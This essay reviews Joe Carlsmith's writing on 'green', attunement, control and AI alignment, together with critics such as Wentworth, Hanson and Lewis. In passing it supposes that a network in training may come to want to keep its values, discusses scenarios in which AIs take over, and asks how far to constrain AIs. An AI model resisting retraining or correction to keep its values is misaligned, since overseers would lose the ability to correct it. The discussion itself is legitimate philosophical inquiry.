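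Carlsmith says he hasn't been able to pin down this kind of respect, and that there may be no version of it that is both coherent and compelling. His feeling for trees depends on their size, age and charisma, which looks arbitrary, and he accepts that the feeling might not survive reflection once he separated it from everything else he cares about. He includes "getting-eaten-by-aliens" among the risks.

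### Joy in what nobody controls

Carlsmith has a stronger case that control leaves out joy. People often enjoy not being in control, whereas in the black translation they accept it only because they have no choice. They usually love someone outside themselves, who can surprise them and look back at them. Wonder and curiosity also depend on meeting something they did not make. Partner dancing and surfing mix action with response, and people sometimes listen to music to let it carry them. The philosopher Martin Buber, whom Carlsmith quotes, located spirit "between man and what he is not", and Carlsmith likewise prefers meeting another being face to face to merging with it. He thinks these tastes are unsurprising in creatures that evolved in a world they could never fully control. He doesn't extend this joy to everything, and still wants people to defeat cancer and the Nazis.

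Carlsmith uses an old story about God to suggest that even a being who could control everything might not want to. In the story, God was at first alone and had complete control, but there was no one to love. So he made free creatures, who could turn toward him or away, and some turned away. Carlsmith does not accept this as an excuse for the world's horrors. He also doubts that a creator could give creatures freedom and leave their values to them, because either the creator or some other process has to produce those values. For the same reason, the makers of an AI cannot escape responsibility by letting it choose its own values from nothing.

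The joys that Carlsmith describes are a good reply to the simplified picture in which every capable agent wants to control as much as possible, but a weaker reply to someone who wants to hold power in reserve. A surfer does not command the wave, but she chooses the beach and can go home when the sea is too rough. Ogion lets the rain fall, though he could stop it. A person might likewise gather enough power to prevent any disaster, use very little of it and keep most of these joys, while everyone else would depend on that person's restraint.

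### Attunement

The blue translation leaves out attunement, the part of green Carlsmith cares about most. In *On attunement*, published four days after "On green", Carlsmith (2024) describes it roughly as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". A person becomes less concerned with herself and more aware of something outside her, which looks both as it always was and strangely new.

Carlsmith's clearest example of attunement comes from the novelist Zadie Smith. For much of her life she hated Joni Mitchell's music, which sounded to her like wailing. One day her husband played it in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey, a ruined church in Wales, and she still hated it. She walked around the ruin in the sun and then found herself humming. Since then, Mitchell's songs have made her cry uncontrollably. Smith doesn't know exactly what happened, but she didn't change her mind by learning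 a new fact about the songs. Carlsmith says attunement often feels more like realising something than like changing a belief.

For Carlsmith, attunement is one way people find out which goals to have. He trusts it far more as a guide to how to live than hunger, lust or fear, though these are more common and often more intense. He sees a gap here in Yudkowsky's kind of rationality, which in his reading begins with desire. People want things, so they want the power to get them, and they want knowledge because it gives them power. This approach is very good for working out how to reach a goal, but beyond the need to get the facts right, it offers almost no guidance on which goals to have.

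These experiences of attunement pull Carlsmith toward moral realism, because they seem to reveal something valuable outside him. He resists that conclusion and thinks morality is probably grounded in what people care about. Attunement may turn out to be a fact about which of his own experiences he trusts most, and he adds that it doesn't play this role for everyone. Still, he takes it seriously without waiting for a theory. He compares himself to a friend who is committed to morality first and to any account of what morality is second. Carlsmith puts attunement first in the same way, and much of his moral effort is a response to what it seems to show him.

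A convert to a destructive cult might report the same quiet, openness and sense of finally seeing. Carlsmith partly addresses this problem by saying that attunement without knowledge isn't the real thing and that facts can change his attitude toward it. But then "attunement" partly means the experiences that turn out well, and someone in the middle of such an experience may not be able to tell whether it is one of them.

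Attunement also matters for what sort of AI people build. A friend of Carlsmith's, a moral realist, fears that engineers who think every mind just chases arbitrary preferences will build machines that do only that, leaving nobody to ask what is worth wanting. Carlsmith thinks his friend is too confident about moral realism but shares the concern, because people who doubt moral facts exist can still want a future in which someone keeps looking and listening.

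### Too much control, and the garden

People who worry about AGI mostly worry that humans will have too little control. In *On green*, Carlsmith adds that if everything goes well, they could have too much. He asks what love would be if people could design their lovers, and where they would find anything wild in a world they had tamed. He is generally sceptical of people who use such losses to deny that utopia would be far better than life now, but something can be lost even when life improves overall.

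Carlsmith would like future people to keep or deepen these joys, and he wonders whether they might choose to leave some of their powers unused, as Ogion does with the rain. He notes that many people are unmoved by visions of the future made of chrome and blue light, but find the same future more appealing when it includes plants and sunlight. This is evidence about what people find attractive today, and he sees the greener visions as a place to start. But his best guess is that much of the future's value lies in more radical changes, and that the wrong sort of green could lead people "catastrophically astray".

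Carlsmith prefers the image of a garden. Gardeners plant, weed and fertilise, but they also let things grow and enjoy what comes up. They control less than Alexander's Gardener, who would run the whole universe, because soil and weather also shape what grows. The difference is one of degree, since somebody still has to decide which plants are weeds.

### The oxytocin explanation

Each year, members of LessWrong review older posts and vote on the best. The round for 2024 was still going in January 2026, when *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked for more critical assessments. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on the forum, reviewed *On green* for that round, and the organiser listed his review among the most interesting in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

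Wentworth's first reaction to the essay was "Screw Green". When he reread it, he guessed that Carlsmith was describing the feeling associated with oxytocin, a hormone best known for its part in companionate love. Most people have this feeling toward family and close community, and some extend it to animals, trees or the whole universe. In Wentworth's account, the oxytocin response evolved because it made babies and families appealing, and the feeling then spread to other things. He thinks he is probably genetically unable to feel it, which would explain why green doesn't appeal to him.

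He also considers whether people with the feeling might judge the world more accurately than he does. He thinks they don't, because human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful, and it would be odd if a mechanism for bonding with babies happened to correct a mistake in that general ability. He concludes that other people value green for its own sake and he does not.

If Wentworth is right, the warm feeling is poor evidence that nature is kind or that a stranger can be trusted, since people would have it either way. His explanation would also weaken the pull toward moral realism that Carlsmith feels, because people could have the sense of touching something valuable beyond themselves even if no such thing existed. But it would not show that green is worthless. By the same account, oxytocin helps explain why parents love their children, and that does not make children matter less.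 Carlsmith himself gives an evolutionary explanation of why people enjoy what they cannot control.

The oxytocin explanation also fits some examples better than others. Humility before a frightening alien is not much like affection for one's family. One reader who feels companionate love strongly, and who at about four had frozen peas thrown out of the window so that they might grow, remembered reacting to the essay as Wentworth did. A single reader proves little, but if oxytocin fully explained the appeal of green, this one should have liked it.

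Another reader argued that green is useful because people have limited foresight and share the world with other minds, so a habit of respect may prevent mistakes they would not see coming if they judged each case separately. Someone else recalled learning to swim as an anxious child. Struggling to stay afloat only filled his nose with water, and the right strategy was to relax and let the water carry him. Wentworth could accept the swimming example without changing his mind, because ordinary facts about floating explain why relaxing works. The argument about habits is harder for him to dismiss, since case-by-case reasoning can't help people avoid mistakes they don't foresee.

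Wentworth may also be too quick to conclude that green is not part of his values. A commenter on *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Love*, another LessWrong post, argued that a person who has never felt joy might still value it, and would not be changing his values by taking a drug that let him feel it. But the same could be true of almost any feeling a person has never had, so the argument gives Wentworth little reason to seek out this feeling in particular.

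## Objections to green, and the case for some control

Wentworth asked where the feeling for green comes from. People can have the feeling and still doubt that it should guide their choices, as Carlsmith sometimes does. In an appendix to *On green*, he examines a part of the outlook he is "especially hesitant about", the idea that a thing's mere existence can be a reason to keep it.

### Cohen's college and the last white rhinos

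The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a professor at All Souls College, Oxford, thought there was at least some reason not to tear the college down and replace it with a better one. His reason was simply that All Souls already existed and was valuable, though he thought other reasons could outweigh this. He called this attitude small-c conservatism. A small-c conservative wants the world to contain valuable things, and also wants to keep the particular ones it already has.

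Carlsmith sees something similar in the grief over the northern white rhino. The last male, Sudan, died in March 2018, leaving two females that cannot bear young. People who cry over the rhinos love this species in particular, much as they love a particular dog or daughter, and don't mourn equally for every species that might have evolved but never did.

Total utilitarianism gives no weight to such attachments. Suppose we can either create a new person who will live for 50 happy years or give a living person another 40. If every year contains the same amount of happiness and nothing else differs, a total utilitarian creates the new person, because 50 years add more happiness than 40. To choose the living person, someone would have to value each of her years more than 1.25 times (50/40) as much as a possible person's. A deep atheist will ask what justifies any extra weight, since the living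 person's only advantage is that nature happened to produce her. Carlsmith doesn't say how large the extra weight should be, and he cares a lot about possible people too.

Some natural behavior would also be terrible to imitate. Slave-making ants raid other colonies, carry off the young and raise them as workers. But Carlsmith thinks the deeper problem is that nature gives no guidance at all. If "nature" means everything real, Styrofoam is as natural as a redwood. Someone might want to spare the redwood because it has survived so long, but cutting it down would be just as natural, and then the tree would not have survived. Anything people can choose to do would be natural if they did it, so telling them to follow nature rules nothing out.

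This objection defeats any appeal to nature as a whole, but it is weaker against Cohen. His reason for conserving things applies only to those that are both real and valuable, which excludes most Styrofoam. Even if All Souls and its replacement both count as nature, only All Souls exists when the choice is made. But Cohen does not say how strong his reason is, so we cannot use it to work out how much better a new college would have to be to justify replacing All Souls.

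Carlsmith replies on green's behalf that deep atheists also trust part of nature. They think nature is all there is, so their own values must be part of it. When Yudkowsky relies on what still resonates with him after reflection, he relies on something that evolution and his upbringing produced. The search for a "true self" resembles Aristotle's idea that the acorn already contains the tree it should become. So nobody with any ethics can reject green just because it moves from what is to what ought to be. Carlsmith concludes that people with a green outlook often trust more of nature than their opponents do.

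The reply leaves both sides facing the same general gap between "is" and "ought", but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about Styrofoam. A person's values can guide her because they favour some outcomes over others, whereas anything that happens is consistent with nature as a whole. Carlsmith concedes this, and has less sympathy for attempts to work out what nature as a whole wants. Someone who wants to save the redwood would do better to say that she cares about old, living things. That makes green one set of values among others, which is close to Wentworth's conclusion.

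### Smallpox and the death of a brother

Respect for what exists is harder to defend when it extends to disease. People with a green outlook often say that death and decay have their season, and they are slow to call anything an enemy. Carlsmith worries that writing so much about receptivity has tempted him to say soft and pretty things, so he begins *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay in the series, by praising yang.

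Carlsmith praises black, the colour of power, for its seriousness. By this he means refusing to pretend that things are easier than they are and keeping the real goal in mind, not a taste for domination. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who warned that a fighter who thinks only of striking or touching his enemy will not be able to cut him. Carlsmith applies the idea to compassion. Someone who says she cares about helping others but never asks whether her help works seems to be missing part of what caring involves.

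Yudkowsky's essay about his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen, has this seriousness. Yudkowsky rejects the usual consolations, such as that Yehuda passed on or is resting in peace, and writes that his brother was "absolutely annihilated". He counts 55 million deaths a year, or 1.8 every second, and writes that he has now seen the face of the enemy. Carlsmith thinks the essay may be the best thing Yudkowsky has written. He takes from it that bad things can be simply bad, without also being sacred or profound. He would still like people to understand a bad thing before they fight it, but they rarely have time to understand it fully.

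In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith gives the example of smallpox, a natural disease that people eradicated, and says he wants more work like that. Nothing he values in green is a reason to miss smallpox, so people can value letting things be without excusing suffering. But he adds that a naive form of green has trouble explaining why curing cancer is acceptable and ending death is not.

Carlsmith doesn't fully solve that problem either. One of his favourite scenes is from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, where Harry destroys a dementor, a creature he recognises as the shadow of death. Carlsmith loves Harry's defiance but finds him too contemptuous when he calls dementors "little nuisances". Carlsmith also says he isn't trying to settle whether mortality has any merits. People who agree that bad things are bad can still disagree about which things are bad. Yehuda's death at nineteen is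 an easy case, but it leaves open what to think about a death at ninety-five.

In the same lecture, Carlsmith warned the students not to conclude that deep atheism is false because someone could use it to justify frightening behaviour. A claim can be both true and dangerous, and then people have to work out how to live with it safely.

### Hanson and the fear of difference

The values of other beings are a harder case than a virus. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued with Yudkowsky about AI, accuses people who fear AI of "othering" the AIs. In his view, they hear that AIs may become very capable and very unlike us, and they want control out of a general fear of difference. He doesn't think "hate" and "intolerance" are too strong for this.

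In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and leave the future worthless. Hanson denies that AIs will be worse in these ways, so he attributes the extra fear to favouritism. He expects companies to build AIs that fit into jobs designed for humans, and laws and incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain us. He also expects future humans to be stranger than people assume, since competition and economic change have always altered human values.

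Carlsmith answers that some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from saying that AIs will fit into the economy to saying that they will share our values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

One reader thought Carlsmith had missed another part of Hanson's case, that AIs may never unite against humans. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they have little else in common. A second reader replied that without many reliably aligned AIs, humans might fare much the same even if the AIs didn't unite. The first reader's point weakens scenarios in which all the AIs act together, but humans could also lose badly in a struggle between rival AIs.

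Hanson's point about future humans is more uncomfortable. Suppose he is right, and human values will drift until our descendants build a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. Carlsmith observes that anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to control it more. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, even one that wants to maximise suffering.

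Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that values changed. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preserving slavery forever would have defeated his own deeper values. Hanson can take little comfort from this, because he doubts that reason had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks those who work on AI alignment should too.

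### Lewis and the poultry-keeper

C. S. Lewis explained this unease in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao and thought cultures everywhere had recognised. He imagined a generation that gained complete control over human nature, so that a few hundred "conditioners" could decide the values of billions who came later. Earlier teachers had also shaped the young, but they answered to the same morality they taught, while the conditioners would manufacture morality to suit themselves. Lewis thought such rule was tyranny unless an objective morality bound both ruler and ruled. He compared the earlier teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper, who handles young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

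In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith takes the charge seriously because success in AI alignment could put people in roughly the conditioners' position. Even if everyone alive took part in a democratic decision, they would be few compared with the people who came after them. Yudkowsky and many others who hope to align AI also doubt that anything like the Tao exists.

Carlsmith first points out that the threat of tyranny isn't evidence that the Tao exists. If it doesn't exist, Lewis's argument makes far too many people tyrants. A mother who teaches her son to share would count as one of Lewis's poultry-keepers, because a small child has no settled values for her to consult. Carlsmith describes the child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Adults are partly clay too, and they reshape one another through friendship, art and argument. If all of this is tyranny, the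 word no longer identifies what is wrong with tyrants.

Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person from altering one. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it toward another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to exist. This differs from breaking into Alice's house at night and rewiring her brain, because Alice never existed. Lewis treats the two kinds of influence as the same.

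Lewis would still call Bob a slave, because someone else decided what he would want. Carlsmith disagrees. He is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks a choice can be free even though it has causes. Suppose Carlsmith creates Bob and gives him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing which Bob will pick. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he picks joy because he loves it. Likewise, if a woman learned that a powerful being had made her to pursue her present goals, she would be just as free to quit her job as she was the day before.

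This is a good argument about freedom, but it doesn't resolve the worry about tyranny. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. He might brainwash nobody, and every copy might be glad to exist, but their gladness can't excuse him, for the reason Carlsmith gave against Hanson. Part of the wrong may be that he left no room for anybody else. Carlsmith also lists ways in which creators with better intentions could go wrong, such as giving new beings too few rights or resources, or misjudging which values they themselves would endorse on reflection. He shows that steering the future can be permissible, but leaves largely open when it is.

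The story of Alice and Bob also fits AI training poorly, because engineers adjust a network again and again rather than creating a finished mind in a single step. Partway through, the network may develop values that it wants to keep. If the engineers carry on, they are rewiring Alice. Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious wrong if the system is a moral patient, and that people should judge it by norms they already have. It matters whether those whose values might change have consented, understand what they are getting into and are free to leave. It also matters how their values are changed. Carlsmith is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

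Carlsmith allows exceptions for defence. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart containing a drug that makes him permanently kind. Carlsmith would permit the shot. The attempted murder justifies it, so nobody may fire the same dart at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks paperclips in her backyard. By the same reasoning, people might be justified in retraining a dangerous AI until it respected basic boundaries, but they would need further justification to turn it into an ideal servant.

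Someone who still finds this too controlling might prefer to leave future values alone. Chance, natural selection and other people would then determine them, and those people would be conditioners in Lewis's sense. Carlsmith sees no reason to favor blind nature, given its record. He adds that humans belong to nature, so whatever they choose, nature will have chosen through them. This is the Styrofoam point again. It implies that leaving things alone has no special authority, but not that any particular act of steering is good. Carlsmith thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to exert that much influence, and that it should grow much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices.

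### Love without trust

Carlsmith ends up close to deep atheism on the facts, but he denies that distrusting the world settles how to feel about it. A father may love his five-year-old son without trusting him with the family's finances, and a mountain may be both deadly and beautiful.

The psychologist Erich Fromm distinguished father love, which depends on a child's merits, from mother love, which stays with the child through every fault. Carlsmith suggests the gender-neutral names "assessment love" and "acceptance love". A parent with acceptance love sees the same faults as one with assessment love, and can make the same predictions, but does not turn away. The writer G. K. Chesterton felt a similar loyalty to the world, which he compared to a family fortress that people have less reason to abandon the more miserable it becomes. This loyalty gives people a reason to fight disease, because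 they want the place they love to be better.

Carlsmith takes his example of forgiveness from *Angels in America*, Tony Kushner's play about the AIDS crisis. Roy Cohn, one of its villains, dies of AIDS without repenting. His nurse Belize wants someone to say the Jewish prayer for the dead and recruits Louis, who hates Cohn and cannot remember the words. The ghost of Ethel Rosenberg, whom Cohn helped send to the electric chair, says them with him. They end the prayer by calling Cohn a son of a bitch, so if they forgive him, they do so without forgetting anything he did.

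Carlsmith's sympathy for green has limits. He thinks people should destroy hell if they found one, and he admits that forgiveness is easier after winning. His distinction between trust and love explains how someone can see the world's horrors clearly and still revere it. It helps much less with decisions, since two people who love the world equally may disagree about how tightly to control AI. Carlsmith says that the right proportion of yin and yang depends on the case, and that he has left many of the hardest questions unaddressed.

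The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, takes a more factual route to a hopeful attitude. He calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He thinks the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, but it allows tiny physical systems such as human beings to understand their surroundings and make small parts of them friendly. Immune systems and courts of law are examples. He thinks we forget how surprising this is because we are so used to it, and that we can easily imagine universes that no creature inside them could understand or control. But he notes that only creatures in a fairly friendly universe are around to be impressed by it.

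Unlike Carlsmith's love for the world, Nielsen's optimism depends on how things turn out. Nielsen worries about Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the idea that many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If so, the same features that let people build friendly places would also let them destroy those places. He says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism. Someone with Carlsmith's attitude could accept the hypothesis and still love the world, but would have just as much reason as Nielsen to keep dangerous technology under control.

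### How much control Carlsmith now wants

In *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the example of Stalin's regime, which feared that peasant capitalism might destroy socialism and killed millions while forcing farms into collectives. Patel suggested that critics of AI alignment may fear a similar zeal in people who want to protect human values from the rest of history. Carlsmith distinguished defence against AIs that attack people, which almost any ethics allows, from attempts to steer where the future eventually goes. He also rejected the search for the right dictator and said that power should grow in an inclusive way, with no single point of failure.

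Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?*, from July 2025, shows how hard that may be to arrange. He asks what happens if some agents, which he calls locusts, want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. A paperclipper might agree to avoid a wasteful race across the galaxies, because it wants something left over for paperclips. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn through resources. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require "a good deal" of constraint on competition, at least on value systems like the locusts'. He accepts that such constraint could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation.

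This brings him nearer to Alexander's Gardener than *On green* did, though he is still looking for a mixture of central control and freedom. How much control the argument supports depends partly on facts that nobody knows. One commenter estimated that there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about such things. He also came to regret the word "locusts", which makes these agents sound like pests before anyone has considered what their world would be like. He ended the talk with Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", whose speaker is a weed, because he wanted to give weeds a voice.

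In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) also says that safe AI development depends on progress in safety, good evaluation of risk, and the ability to hold AI capabilities back when safety requires it. Holding them back takes both yang, to stop the developers who would press ahead, and yin, for everyone to leave a powerful technology unbuilt for a while.
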